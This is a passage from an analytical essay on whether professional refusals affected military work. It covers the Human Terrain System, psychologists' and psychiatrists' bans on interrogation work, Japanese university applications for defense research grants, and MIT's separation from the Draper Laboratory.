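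The anthropologists' absence could still have harmed HTS if they were better at the job than the people who took it, but Price doubts that they were. He writes that people from the humanities also excelled, that an Army study from West Point had suggested the same in 2008, and that HTS never managed to define success for its social scientists. Yet he also warns that hostility from academics, which both HTS and the Army's Project Camelot in the 1960s faced, would reduce the quality of recruits for any successor. Both claims can be true if the hostility deterred good candidates in every discipline, including those whose associations never issued a statement, but Price does not measure this effect.

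The high pay isn't good evidence of a shortage either. Green lists high starting salaries among the things that attracted unqualified applicants, and the supply equation implies that pay rises when experts withdraw. But Davies explains that federal rules required extra pay for combat zones, hardship and time away from home, and that staff worked very long hours. He cites a State Department official who expected to receive about $250,000 for a tour with a civilian reconstruction team in Iraq. Since other civilian programs in the same wars paid on this scale, we can't use HTS salaries to measure the effect of the anthropologists' refusal.

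Academic opinion may have influenced one HTS expense, an $8 million contract given to the Georgia Tech Research Institute in September 2008 to redesign the program's training. Fondacaro thought the existing trainers, many of them former special operations soldiers, neglected academic subjects. According to the National Defense University study, which Sims quotes, there was also a belief that academics would take the training more seriously if Georgia Tech ran it. The founders had also hoped to win over universities by keeping their research unclassified. Price writes that under Hamilton the program restricted almost all of its output and classified much of it as secret, which practically ended any chance of working with academics. The managers evidently cared about academic approval in the early years and later found they could run the program without it.

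### The departures of 2009

HTS did once lose a large share of its staff in a few months, which offers a comparison with the response to the board's statement. A new agreement between the United States and Iraq put American contractors under Iraqi law from January 2009. HTS feared that Iraqi police would arrest its people, so it told all 150 members of its deployed teams to become government employees by May 31 or go home. The change reduced their pay and created months of confusion over contracts, travel orders and timesheets. Green writes that more than a third of the deployed workforce quit.

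Other counts differ somewhat. The Center for Naval Analyses, a defense research organization, estimated the loss at 30 percent, including people who did not qualify for the government posts. HTS told congressional staff that 256 people, or 89 percent, had switched to those posts between April 2009 and January 2010. Sims suggests that many had already left by April, so the program's figure omits them. Green's account is more believable on this point because he was writing in praise of HTS and had no reason to exaggerate the loss.

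None of these accounts describes a similar exodus after October 2007. When a third of the staff left in 2009, several investigators noticed and the program nearly had to withdraw its teams, so an equally large walkout over ethics would have been hard to miss. However, people who had already joined a controversial program had probably accepted the controversy. The board's statement was more likely to deter people who had not yet applied, and resignation records would not include them. The 2009 departures do show that HTS staff were very sensitive to pay and conditions, and apparently much less sensitive to the opinion of the American Anthropological Association.

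### Growth after the refusal

The Army began in 2006 with a trial of five teams costing about $20 million. Green writes that commanders in the field liked the idea before all five had deployed, and that within a year the Army required 26 teams. The Army had already decided on this increase by late 2007, when the association summarized its objections for the public, and the expansion went ahead.

In 2009, two years after the board's statement, a congressional committee backed $90.6 million to bring the program to 26 teams, a decision criticized in CounterPunch's *Congress Rewards Failure, Puts Personnel in Harms Way* (2009). The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to set up teams for its commands in the Pacific, Latin America and Africa. A contract briefing that year listed a need for 40 to 50 new staff a month (CounterPunch, 2009).

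| Date | What anthropologists did | Size of the program | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Commission at work on military employment in general | Plan for five teams, about $20 million | Green |
| Late 2007 | Board's disapproval, first commission report, pledge | Six teams deployed, plan for 26, $41 million | American Anthropological Association |
| 2009 | Second commission report (December) | Committee backing for $90.6 million to reach 26 teams | CounterPunch |
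| 2010 | Continued opposition | More than 500 employees at the peak | González |
| Fiscal year 2012 | Continued opposition | Budget of $135 million | Sims |
| September 2014 | Continued opposition | Closure | Sims |

Price says the number of teams eventually reached 31. In the *USA Today* report *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, Vanden Brook (2015) puts spending from 2007 to 2014 at $726 million or more, while Green and Price both say almost $800 million. González calls HTS the most expensive social science program in history.

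The refusal may have slowed this growth without stopping it. In late 2007 the association understood that all 26 teams would be running within a year, but the committee was still voting money to reach that number in 2009. Trouble finding social scientists could have caused some of the delay, as could the four-month training course, the dispute between HTS and its contractor, or the conversion to government employment. Nobody has separated these causes, and the contracting problems are much better documented than any effect of the boycott.

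Congress's decision to withhold money from HTS is the best candidate for a legitimacy effect. Green reports that between late 2009 and early 2010, Congress withheld tens of millions of dollars from the program's budget and ordered the Center for Naval Analyses to assess it. The House Armed Services Committee had already asked for an independent assessment, due by March 1, 2010. According to Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009), the committee cited both anecdotal evidence that the teams helped and less flattering press accounts. The committee's request was public by September 2009, so the association's December 2009 report can't have prompted it.

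Green blames the withheld money on mismanagement. In 2009 HTS had one timekeeper, a soldier with no background in civilian finance, and employees regularly claimed to work more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Unhappy staff complained to the Army's inspector general and to members of Congress. The Army opened a formal investigation, and HTS's parent command began an audit. In this episode, HTS's own employees seem to have done the most to put it in financial trouble. They could report on its payroll because they had joined the program, unlike the anthropologists who stayed away.

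The ethics controversy may have made legislators more willing to listen to those complaints. If so, someone in Congress would probably have cited the anthropologists when the funding ended. The closest example is a remark from early 2014 by Duncan Hunter, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, who wanted to end a program "with its controversy and highly questionable need". He did not say which controversy he meant, and by then there had also been scandals over fraud, racism and sexual harassment. Hunter also seems to have been a consistent opponent rather than a former supporter.

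### What the assessments can show

Researchers from West Point, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Center for Naval Analyses and the National Defense University asked brigade commanders about their teams. Davies combined the results and found that the overwhelming majority of commanders considered the teams useful and often wanted more of them. Price adds that commanders credited the teams with reducing the number of violent operations and improving the design of local projects.

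HTS had critics inside the military. One brigade commander in Iraq told an Army investigator that he relied very little on his team and thought its surveys made local people anxious. Connable, a Marine Corps major, argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009) that HTS was undermining the armed forces' own efforts to build lasting cultural knowledge. The National Defense University study found that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". *USA Today* quoted that line as a verdict on HTS, but Davies objects that he and his co-authors were mainly criticizing the Army, which had never fully adopted counterinsurgency methods.

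The commanders' favorable answers should be given somewhat less weight. Sims notes that the samples of commanders varied, and one consisted of only nine. Davies found that team members judged their own teams far more harshly than the commanders did, and the members were in a better position to know how good the research was. A commander responsible for 3,000 soldiers may be grateful for any extra help. González suspects that criticizing a program General David Petraeus favored was bad for an officer's career.

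Even a perfect survey of commanders would not measure the effect of the refusal. It could show whether brigades with a team did better than brigades without one, and the West Point researchers did interview commanders who had no team. Measuring the refusal's effect would require comparing teams that had an anthropologist with similar teams that had, for instance, a political scientist instead. The program had so few anthropologists that there would hardly have been enough teams to compare. So nobody can say whether the refusal lowered the program's quality or only changed its staff.

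### Why the program ended

HTS closed on September 30, 2014, and hardly anyone outside noticed. González discovered the closure the following June, after phoning the headquarters and getting no answer. The Army told *USA Today* that there was "no longer a requirement for HTS teams in theater". The program attached researchers to American brigades, which had left Iraq and were leaving Afghanistan. Inside Higher Ed reported the closure and commented that the anthropologists' protests had not stopped the program.

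Davies strongly defends the Army's explanation. He points out that the misconduct journalists kept citing dated from 2007 to 2010, and that the program continued for another four years. He adds that the Army was closing or shrinking other irregular warfare offices, including its Irregular Warfare Center, because its leaders wanted to return to preparing for conventional war. If the Army was cutting programs that no scholarly association had condemned at the same time, the condemnation is not needed to explain why HTS ended.

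González, a leading opponent of the program, did not credit the boycott with ending it, though he had good reason to if he believed it had worked. He lists the troop withdrawals first, then the disgrace of Petraeus (the program's most powerful patron), investigative journalism, Hunter's campaign, and the Pentagon's new enthusiasm for drones and big data. Anthropologists kept up their opposition, he writes, but the newest critics were reporters and a congressman. Two years later, in the abstract of *Ethnographic Intelligence* (González, 2017), he attributed the program's end partly to the withdrawal from Iraq and the declining popularity of counterinsurgency.

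Price, who would have liked to keep HTS, gives the critics more credit. He writes that criticism from *USA Today*, the independent journalist John Stanton and anthropologists "hurried" the program to its end. He cites no internal document to support this and doesn't say how much longer the program might have lasted without the criticism. He also describes automatic budget cuts and departing brigades, which would have ended it anyway.

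His view is more plausible as an explanation of why nobody rescued HTS. A military requirement exists only when a commander asks for something, and a commander can decline to ask for a program with a bad reputation. From 2012 the managers tried to sell HTS as a way to study countries before a war broke out. Congress permitted a pilot for Pacific Command in the defense authorization act for 2015, and in March 2015 General Ray Odierno, the head of the Army, included it in a list of things the Army would do if it had the money, but the money did not come. An Army reserve officer told González that HTS staff had become "sort of surplus" and were looking for customers.

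The anthropologists may have helped discourage commanders from requesting teams, but a commander who had heard of HTS by 2014 had probably also heard about the timesheets, the harassment and the teams that fell apart in the field. No published paper describes a commander turning down a team because of the association's disapproval. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that criticism in general, which the anthropologists began, made the program harder to save once its war was over.

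### The office that remained

In February 2016 *USA Today* reported that the Army had revived HTS as the Global Cultural Knowledge Network. An unnamed defense official told the newspaper that the network belonged to HTS, had a budget of about $1.2 million a year and was staffed by two officers, two civilian employees and five contractors. The official added that the Army could expand it if more money became available.

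Davies replies that this was neither new nor a revival. The trade publication *Inside Defense* had described the network in July 2015, and its staff answered questions from units preparing to deploy without going to war zones. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to call the network. It descended from HTS, and Price writes that it kept the program's library of research. But its budget was less than 1 percent of what HTS had received in 2012, and it had given up the practice that the anthropologists objected to most, sending researchers out among civilians alongside soldiers.

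Gary Phillips, a senior intelligence adviser at the parent command, called the network a nucleus that the Army could enlarge. He also said that his command should never again send social scientists to a battlefield. If the Army follows that advice, the anthropologists will get what they wanted, but the reason Phillips gave was that the command lacks the administrative staff to support social scientists.

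Other organizations also took over parts of the task. Davies writes that Special Operations Command had built a similar capability. Price found contractors advertising for sociocultural analysts from at least 2012, for jobs that usually required a top secret clearance and often only a bachelor's degree. Few university anthropologists could have taken those jobs, so their association had little labor to withhold.

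## Psychiatrists, psychologists and military interrogation

The Human Terrain System could hire from six disciplines, so it was hard to tell what effect the absence of one had. Military interrogation is a better test of whether the military could replace a profession that refused, because the Pentagon took its advisers on detainees' behavior from only two, psychiatry and psychology. When the American Psychiatric Association refused in 2006, psychologists could take over. The American Psychological Association banned the work in 2015, which left both professions with policies against it.

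The Pentagon calls these advisers behavioral science consultants, and they do not treat detainees. Rules issued in June 2006 allowed them to assess a prisoner's character and personality, train interrogators, and advise on lawful ways to question a particular person, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Limits Medical Role in Questioning*.

The government also had a legal reason to consult experts. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that by "consulting with experts" an interrogator could show he had not intended to cause severe mental pain, according to Hoffman's *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015), an investigation that the psychologists' association commissioned. If experts refused, the government could therefore lose a legal defense as well as their labor.

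### The Pentagon turns to psychologists

In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association declared that no psychiatrist should participate directly in the interrogation of anyone in custody. Its *Position Statement on Psychiatric Participation in Interrogation of Detainees* (2019), which it has since reapproved, defines direct participation as being in the room, asking or suggesting questions, or advising on specific techniques for particular detainees. Psychiatrists may still teach interrogators about mental illness and the possible effects of interrogation techniques.

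The Pentagon issued rules on June 6 under which physicians, including psychiatrists, would not ordinarily serve as consultants but could do so when no qualified psychologist was available. Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006) says that William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, indicated to reporters the next day that the psychologists' association was closer to the military's position and that this had contributed to the choice of psychologists. This evidence is unusually direct because a senior official gave the difference between the two societies as a reason at the time.

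But psychologists probably had an advantage before the vote in May 2006. The Pentagon had originally planned to publish the rules with a new Army Field Manual, which objections in Congress delayed, so officials must have started drafting them earlier. Hoffman found that in mid-2005 the Army Surgeon General's office was already developing its policy from a draft by two military psychologists, Morgan Banks and Debra Dunivin. The vote came too late to influence that draft, but the psychiatrists' association already had stricter guidelines than the psychologists' association, and those may have influenced it.

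After the vote, the military began staffing the consultation teams with psychologists alone, according to The New York Sun's *Psychologists Are Split Over Gitmo*. But in October 2006 the Army issued a memo that still set standards for both psychiatrists and psychologists in interrogations. Psychiatric News published excerpts in *Army Document at Odds With Ethics*. It also reported that by 2008 four psychiatrists had attended part of the Army's training for consultants, though this doesn't show that they later advised interrogators.

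On the ladder of outcomes, this comes closest to changed staffing only. Psychologists were at least as natural a choice for the job as psychiatrists. Stephen Behnke, then the ethics director of the psychologists' association, told Psychiatric News that interrogation was "an inherently psychological practice". He was defending his association's policy, but medical training would probably have made little difference to a consultant who was not supposed to treat anyone.

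### From permission to prohibition

The American Psychological Association had approved the work a year before the psychiatrists rejected it. In June 2005 a task force met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on national security interrogations. Less than a week later the board declared an emergency and adopted the task force's report as policy. A staff member wrote that an assistant to Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, would be waiting by the fax machine for a copy.

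The association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, in November 2014 to find out how this had happened. His team interviewed 148 people and reviewed more than 50,000 documents. Hoffman concluded that association officials, chiefly Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own. He concluded that they mainly wanted to please a department that had done a great deal for the profession, and also wanted psychology to keep growing in this area. Behnke and four other psychologists named in Hoffman's report denied wrongdoing and sued for defamation, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate* (2018).

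In the simple model of replacement, replacements are individuals who respond to higher pay. If Hoffman is right, that model is incomplete, because here a professional society helped keep the work open to its members and no pay rise was needed to bring them in.

Members of the American Psychological Association who opposed its policy forced a referendum in 2008 and won. Under the new policy, psychologists were not to work at detention sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for a detainee or for an independent human rights group. Physicians for Human Rights (2008), which had campaigned for the change, called it "a historic victory". In October the association informed President Bush of the new policy by letter.

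Psychologists nevertheless continued to work with detainees at Guantánamo for another seven years. This counts against the theory that a refusal works once no similar profession is left to do the work, because psychiatrists had already refused in 2006. Psychologists may have stayed partly because they had little reason to fear punishment. In 2008 the association's ethics code still allowed them to obey a law or an order that conflicted with the code if the conflict could not be resolved. Physicians for Human Rights reported that the association changed that clause in 2010 so that nobody could use it "to justify or defend violating human rights". Psychologists stayed at Guantánamo after that change too. Hoffman also found that the association had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them.

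Hoffman's report came out in July 2015. On August 7 the association's council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, according to the association's press release, *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015). The ban covers interrogations by the military, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and their contractors. It exempts domestic law enforcement, and psychologists may still give general advice on humane interrogation policy. At Guantánamo they could treat American troops, but the 2008 conditions applied to any work with detainees.

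The council also instructed the American Psychological Association to ask the government to withdraw psychologists from interrogations. The association explained that withdrawal would protect them "from the consequences of violating their obligations" under the ethics code. It had sent letters making the request by the end of October, when Physicians for Human Rights welcomed them.

### The withdrawal from Guantánamo

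In mid-December 2015 General John Kelly, the head of US Southern Command, ordered psychologists out of most work with detainees at Guantánamo. Two weeks later the New York Times reported the order in an article that the Miami Herald also ran, as *New Guantánamo policy*. Six psychologists had served there at a time, and as many as 12 over the year. They stopped observing detainee interviews and giving the military feedback on detainees' behavior. They also left the psychiatric unit and the programs meant to help detainees socialize.

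A spokeswoman said that the psychologists were licensed volunteers, bound by their profession's ethical guidelines, and that "Gen. Kelly will not jeopardize them losing their credentials". The association had given almost the same reason in its request.

The order affected treatment and intelligence work differently. Psychiatrists, nurses and Navy corpsmen took over detainees' mental health care, so treatment changed only in who provided it. The report mentions no replacement for the psychologists who had observed interviews.

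Pentagon officials disliked the ban. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016), Brad Carson, the acting undersecretary for personnel and readiness, made an "urgent request" to speak to the association, and in January 2016 he asked it in writing to revisit its "blanket prohibition". In 2006 the Pentagon had responded to the psychiatrists by preferring another profession. This time Carson asked the psychologists to change their policy, which suggests that the ban caused the Pentagon some inconvenience. But an association official who took part in the call wrote that Carson's main concern was mental health care for detainees, so his request is weak evidence that interrogators missed the psychologists' advice.

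### How real was the threat to licenses?

Many states use the association's ethics code in licensing psychologists. A psychologist who loses a license loses civilian work as well as the military post. Army managers did not have to worry about this when the anthropologists' association condemned the Human Terrain System, because that association could not enforce its code.

The legal threat was weaker than Kelly's order implied, because the ban was not among the code's enforceable standards. Valtin (2015), a blogger who had long criticized the association, quotes an email in which one of its lawyers confirmed this eleven days after the vote. He adds that an early draft would have asked state boards to review complaints "with prejudice" against psychologists who refused to leave Guantánamo, but the final version dropped this request. Private individuals had already filed complaints with state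 boards over interrogations, and all of them had failed. One state licensing official asked him how a board could prosecute such cases when the federal government would not.

The association sent mixed signals. Its spokeswoman told NPR's Temple-Raston (2015) that someone could still seek an investigation of a member who broke the new policy, and a military psychologist could reasonably worry about being investigated. Twelve people rotating through six posts would have served about six months each, and even a small chance of losing a career is a lot to risk for so short a tour. The belief that a board might act was probably enough to deter psychologists, whether or not any board would have acted.

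Kelly also lost little by obeying the ban. His spokeswoman said that no interrogations were taking place at Guantánamo, only voluntary interviews that detainees had asked for. A commander who urgently wanted intelligence might have risked defying the ban, or used the 2006 rule that let psychiatrists serve when psychologists were unavailable. The psychiatrists' policy carried no penalty and would not have stopped him. In a later post, Valtin (2016) criticized activists for celebrating the psychologists' withdrawal without objecting to the psychiatrists who might replace them.

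The psychologists' ban therefore had more effect than the psychiatrists' statement, but comparing the two can't show why. The threat to licenses, the Hoffman scandal and the end of interrogations at Guantánamo all distinguish 2015 from both 2006 and 2008. The lack of a willing second profession may have helped, but it was clearly not sufficient, since psychologists stayed in 2008 even though the psychiatrists had already refused.

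### Interrogation after the ban

The ban came too late to affect the worst abuses. The CIA's harsh interrogation program was already declining in 2005, and President Obama ended it in 2009. Guantánamo has held about 780 prisoners, but only 107 remained when Kelly's order became public.

His order also applied only to Guantánamo. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an FBI-led unit that questions terrorism suspects overseas, employed psychologists and had told the American Psychological Association that it was concerned about the ban. In August 2017, after reports that Americans had taken part in questioning Yemeni prisoners, the association was still asking the government to withdraw psychologists from any role in national security interrogations. Either some psychologists had stayed in such work or the association could not tell whether they had.

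The Pentagon then made psychologists central to the job. A Department of Defense instruction of September 2019, *Behavioral Science Support (BSS) for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations*, allows only licensed clinical psychologists with doctorates to serve as consultants, assisted by technicians they supervise. The consultants may observe interrogations and advise on them, both of which the association forbids, but may not conduct or direct them. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) observed that psychologists had done such work for years and that the instruction formalized their role. Officials are unlikely to have required a license if they still expected state boards to punish participants.

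The instruction also contains limits that critics had wanted. Consultants may not look at detainees' medical records, whereas the 2006 rules only required staff to log such access. This change can't be credited to the 2015 ban, because Hoffman describes a consultant who complained in about 2006 that Guantánamo had recently cut off her colleagues' access. The instruction also makes the work voluntary and forbids punishing anyone who declines it. This protects psychologists who agree with their association, but the Pentagon can still fill the posts with psychologists who disagree.

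### Attempts to loosen the ban

Military psychologists soon tried to change the policy from inside the association. In August 2016 the council considered letting psychologists return to Guantánamo and other detention sites, then postponed the discussion until February, according to The Colorado Independent's *Do No Harm* (2016).

A narrower proposal, put to a vote in August 2018, would have let military psychologists work at such sites "in a health care role". Sally Harvey, who helped write it, argued that detainees should have access to psychological treatment if they wanted it. She had a point, because the existing exception for independent psychologists was useless at Guantánamo, where the military did not admit civilian ones. Opponents replied that torture survivors deeply mistrusted military psychologists and that the military should let independent ones in. They also had reason to suspect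 that treatment was only a first step, since The Intercept found that the proposal's supporters had also sought a role in "humane interrogations" in an earlier memo.

The council first voted 55 to 45 percent against postponing the decision, as 48 Hills reported, and then rejected the proposal by about two to one. Only 40 detainees were left at Guantánamo at the time. The Nation's *Psychologists Are Standing Up Against Torture at Gitmo* noted that a third of the council had been ready to send psychologists back, three years after an almost unanimous vote to keep them out.

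The ban remains in place. The American Psychological Association's *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights* list no change to it. The association has also adopted guidelines for psychologists who support military and intelligence operations, which run until the end of 2028, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In August 2026 a task force was still revising the ethics code, according to the program for the association's *Ethics Committee Presents* sessions. The association could use the revision to write the ban into its enforceable standards, which would give state boards firmer grounds to act against a psychologist who takes the Pentagon's job.

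## Counts before and after refusals in Japan and on American campuses

Unlike the Human Terrain System, the Japanese defense ministry's research grants have application figures. The ministry counts applications each year by the type of institution leading the project, and the counts begin two years before the country's main scientific body criticized the grants.

### The Science Council of Japan and the grant scheme

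The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949, differs from a typical professional society. It represents scientists in every discipline, they can't simply join it, and until 2026 it was part of the government, though its independence was guaranteed. But like most societies, it can only advise.

In 1950 and again in 1967, the Council vowed that scientists would never take part in research for the purpose of war. Its 2017 statement dealt with the defense ministry's new grants. According to an editorial in a Nagano newspaper, 信濃毎日新聞's *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), the Council expressed strong concern that the scheme clearly had a military purpose, and said that it stood by its two earlier statements. The Council asked universities to set up their own technical and ethical reviews of grant applications, but did not forbid anyone to apply.

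This request mattered because the scheme requires researchers to have their institution's consent to apply. Shinshu University, for example, refused consent until November 2025 because the military might use the results.

Japan's defense ministry opened its research funding scheme in 2015. 阿曽沼 (2015), an official at the ministry's acquisition agency, explained in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* that the line between civilian and defense technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted to draw on good civilian work. The scheme pays only for basic research. Outside experts choose the projects, and researchers may publish their results. In 2026 the grants ranged from 13 million yen a year to 2 billion yen over five years.

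The figures through 2025 and the 2026 budget come from the agency's guide for applicants, 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026). The ministry announced the other 2026 figures that October. "Universities" includes technical colleges, and "companies" includes research foundations.

| Fiscal year | University applications | Other applications (public institutes + companies) | Total applications | University applications per 100 others | Projects chosen (led by universities) | Budget, billion yen |
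|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 (22 + 29) | 109 | 114 | 9 (4) | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 (11 + 10) | 44 | 110 | 10 (5) | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 (27 + 55) | 104 | 27 | 14 (0) | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 61 (12 + 49) | 73 | 20 | 20 (3) | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 (33 + 59) | 101 | 10 | 21 (3) | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 111 (40 + 71) | 120 | 8 | 21 (2) | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 79 (30 + 49) | 91 | 15 | 23 (5) | 10.1 |
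| 2022 | 11 | 91 (36 + 55) | 102 | 12 | 24 (1) | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 96 (27 + 69) | 119 | 24 | 23 (5) | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 (55 + 104) | 203 | 28 | 25 (8) | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 217 (83 + 134) | 340 | 57 | 49 (20) | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 560 | 108 | 47 (30) | 12.9 (draft) |

The budget figures show the value of the contracts the ministry could sign, which is more than it spent in the year. For 2023, 防衛省's *安全保障技術研究推進制度* (2023) gives 11.2 billion yen in contracts and 9.6 billion yen in spending.

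### Did the statement reduce applications?

The largest fall in university applications before the recovery was in 2016, from 58 to 23. The Council's statement can't explain this fall because it came a year later. Applications also fell by 59 percent among companies and public institutes, compared with 60 percent among universities. An argument about academic ethics should not have deterred companies as much as universities. The low chance of funding is a likelier reason, since the ministry had funded only 9 of the 109 proposals in the first year.

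The Council issued its statement in March 2017. The calls for 2019, 2025 and 2026 all opened in March and closed in May, so if the 2017 call followed the same calendar, most applicants would have known about the statement before the deadline. Universities sent 22 applications that year, one fewer than in 2016, even though the budget had just grown eighteenfold and applications from everyone else nearly quadrupled. If university applications had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90. Over the next three years they fell to 9, while applications from companies and institutes rose to 111.

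The statement and the larger budget arrived almost together, so the budget could explain the gap if large grants suited companies better. 防衛省's *令和元年度安全保障技術研究推進制度 応募概要* (2019) allows a partial check because it breaks down the 57 applications to the first call of 2019 by size of grant. All six applications for large grants came from companies. Universities sent only 8 of the 51 applications for smaller grants, or about 19 for every 100 from other applicants. In 2015 and 2016, they had sent more applications than all other applicants combined. So large grants can't account for the whole gap, though the larger budget may also have led companies to notice the scheme and apply for its smaller grants.

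Something specific to universities probably kept them away after 2017. The Council's statement is the obvious candidate, but the figures don't distinguish its effect from those of campus protests, bad publicity or a university's own ban. The statement may have led to some of those bans, though others might have come anyway. The two earlier vows don't seem to have been enough by themselves, since university researchers submitted 58 proposals in 2015, when both were in place.

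The counts also cover only the institution that leads each project. University researchers can join as partners, and the ministry lets partner institutions keep their names out of its announcements. Some professors who stopped leading projects may therefore have continued as partners.

### Who did the research instead

From 2018 to 2022 the ministry chose 109 projects, of which companies led 53, public institutes 42 and universities 14. It received more than four applications for every project it funded, and the program's budget stayed close to 10 billion yen. On the ladder of outcomes, these years seem to count only as changed staffing.

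The ministry may still have ended up with somewhat weaker projects. From 2018 to 2022, outside experts accepted 26 percent of university proposals and 22 percent of the others. Universities also did slightly better in 2025 (16 percent against 13 percent) and 2026 (10 percent against 6 percent). If the experts judged on merit alone, the missing university proposals would have been at least as good as those that replaced them, and a few would have displaced weaker projects. But the differences are small, and the universities that still applied from 2018 to 2022 may have been unusually keen or well prepared. These figures don't show that any military equipment arrived later or worked worse.

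### Why universities came back

By 2026 universities were sending slightly more applications than everyone else combined, as they had in 2015. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defense minister, said academia's attitude to defense had clearly changed (J-CAST ニュース, *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」*, 2026). A ministry official credited the ministry's promotion of the scheme, according to a report from Japan's Kyodo news agency relayed by a Russian state outlet (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增*, 2026). Both men had an interest in describing the rise as a success. Promotion could help explain why applications from companies and institutes also grew, but university applications grew much faster.

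The ministry had also made the terms more attractive to universities. In 2025 it began offering subsidies as well as research contracts. It also offered multi-year contracts more widely that year (环球杂志, *日本这盘棋，下得有点大*, 2026). Private companies can't apply for the subsidies. Researchers with a subsidy own their inventions, and the equipment they buy goes to their institution, whereas equipment bought under a contract normally goes to the ministry's agency when the project ends. In 2026 the ministry added medical topics, including trauma care and post-traumatic stress, which might attract researchers who would refuse to work on missiles. Of that year's 47 projects, 11 were medical.

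These changes probably account for much of the jump after 2024, but they can't have started the recovery, because university applications had already doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024. Lack of money can't explain the timing by itself either. The government has been cutting its support for national universities since 2004, so they were already short of money in the years when they stayed away.

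The change in the security climate fits the dates better. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Japan adopted a new security strategy that December. The Ministry of Defense (防衛省) reports in *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026) that its main defense budget rose from 6.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2023 to 8.8 trillion in 2026. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the softening of the universities' anti-war stance to both geopolitical instability and financial pressure.

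The Council's position may have shifted at about the same time. Misato Matsuoka, an associate professor at Teikyo University, told the South China Morning Post that since 2022 the Council had taken a more balanced view of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Мулько (2026) relayed her comment in *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, an article for a Russian state outlet. If she is right, the refusal weakened just before applications rose, as one would expect if it had been holding them down. But the war in Ukraine could have caused both changes, and we can't tell from yearly counts which explanation is right.

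Three projects at Shinshu University won grants in the first call after it lifted its ban, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. In its editorial, 信濃毎日新聞 complained that the university's leaders rushed the decision and ignored objections from staff and students. Eleven universities, including Shinshu, Osaka, Keio and Nagoya, won for the first time in 2026. Nagoya kept some control over participation. In a notice to staff, *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026), 名古屋大学 told anyone who wanted to take part, even as a partner, to contact its research security office three weeks ahead.

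The ministry is still adjusting the terms. In November 2026 it planned to turn the whole scheme into subsidies in principle, to attract more universities and institutes, according to 凤凰卫视's *日防卫省拟扩大民间参与军事科研* (2026). If the universities' absence prompted these concessions, their refusal changed the terms of the work, though mainly in ways that made it easier to accept. No published ministry paper seems to give their absence as the reason. But the ministry chose subsidies that companies can't receive, which suggests that officials were thinking about the institutions that had stayed away.

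### The law that reorganized the Council

In June 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law turning the Council from a state body into a separate corporation, and the change took effect in October 2026. The government argued that this would make the Council more independent. The Nagano editorial argues instead that the law gave the government more room to interfere, and it traces the political pressure on the Council to the 2017 statement.

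There is some evidence for that account. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars the Council had nominated as members, and never gave specific reasons. That November the science minister, Shinji Inoue, said he had asked the Council to consider dual-use research. Ministers clearly wanted the Council to change its position, but this doesn't show that they reorganized it for that reason. Some of the rejected scholars had criticized the government over other matters, including its security laws.

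The editorial also suggests that the reorganization weakened resistance and so helped applications to spread, but the dates don't support this well. University applications had already nearly tripled in the 2025 call, which closed on May 21 (防衛省, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について*, 2025), three weeks before parliament passed the law. The 2026 call closed more than four months before the new corporation existed. The long political fight may have discouraged the Council's defenders earlier, but the law itself can't have started the recovery.

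### MIT and Stanford let their laboratories go

In Japan, the question was whether professors would apply for military money. Some American universities already had large military laboratories in 1969, and protesters wanted the universities to stop or change the work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford both responded by giving up a laboratory.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and worked on guidance for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. Poseidon was a main target of the protests. The laboratory had around 2,000 staff and a yearly budget of more than $50 million. MIT first considered keeping it and moving it towards civilian problems, but civilian agencies had too little money to offer (Dorothy Nelkin, *The University and Military Research*, 1972). In May 1970 MIT announced that it would separate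 from the laboratory. MIT had already renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and in July 1973 the Draper Laboratory became an independent nonprofit company.

The Draper Laboratory continued its weapons work after separating from MIT. Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), follows the laboratory's engineers from Poseidon to the Navy's Trident missiles and the guidance technology for the Air Force's MX. They stayed in Cambridge and kept the same main military customer. The separation changed who employed them, and MIT was no longer responsible for what they built.

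The linguist Noam Chomsky expected this. He sat on the panel MIT set up to review its laboratories, and he opposed both the weapons work and the separation. He wanted to keep the laboratory on campus, where people could see the work and argue about it.

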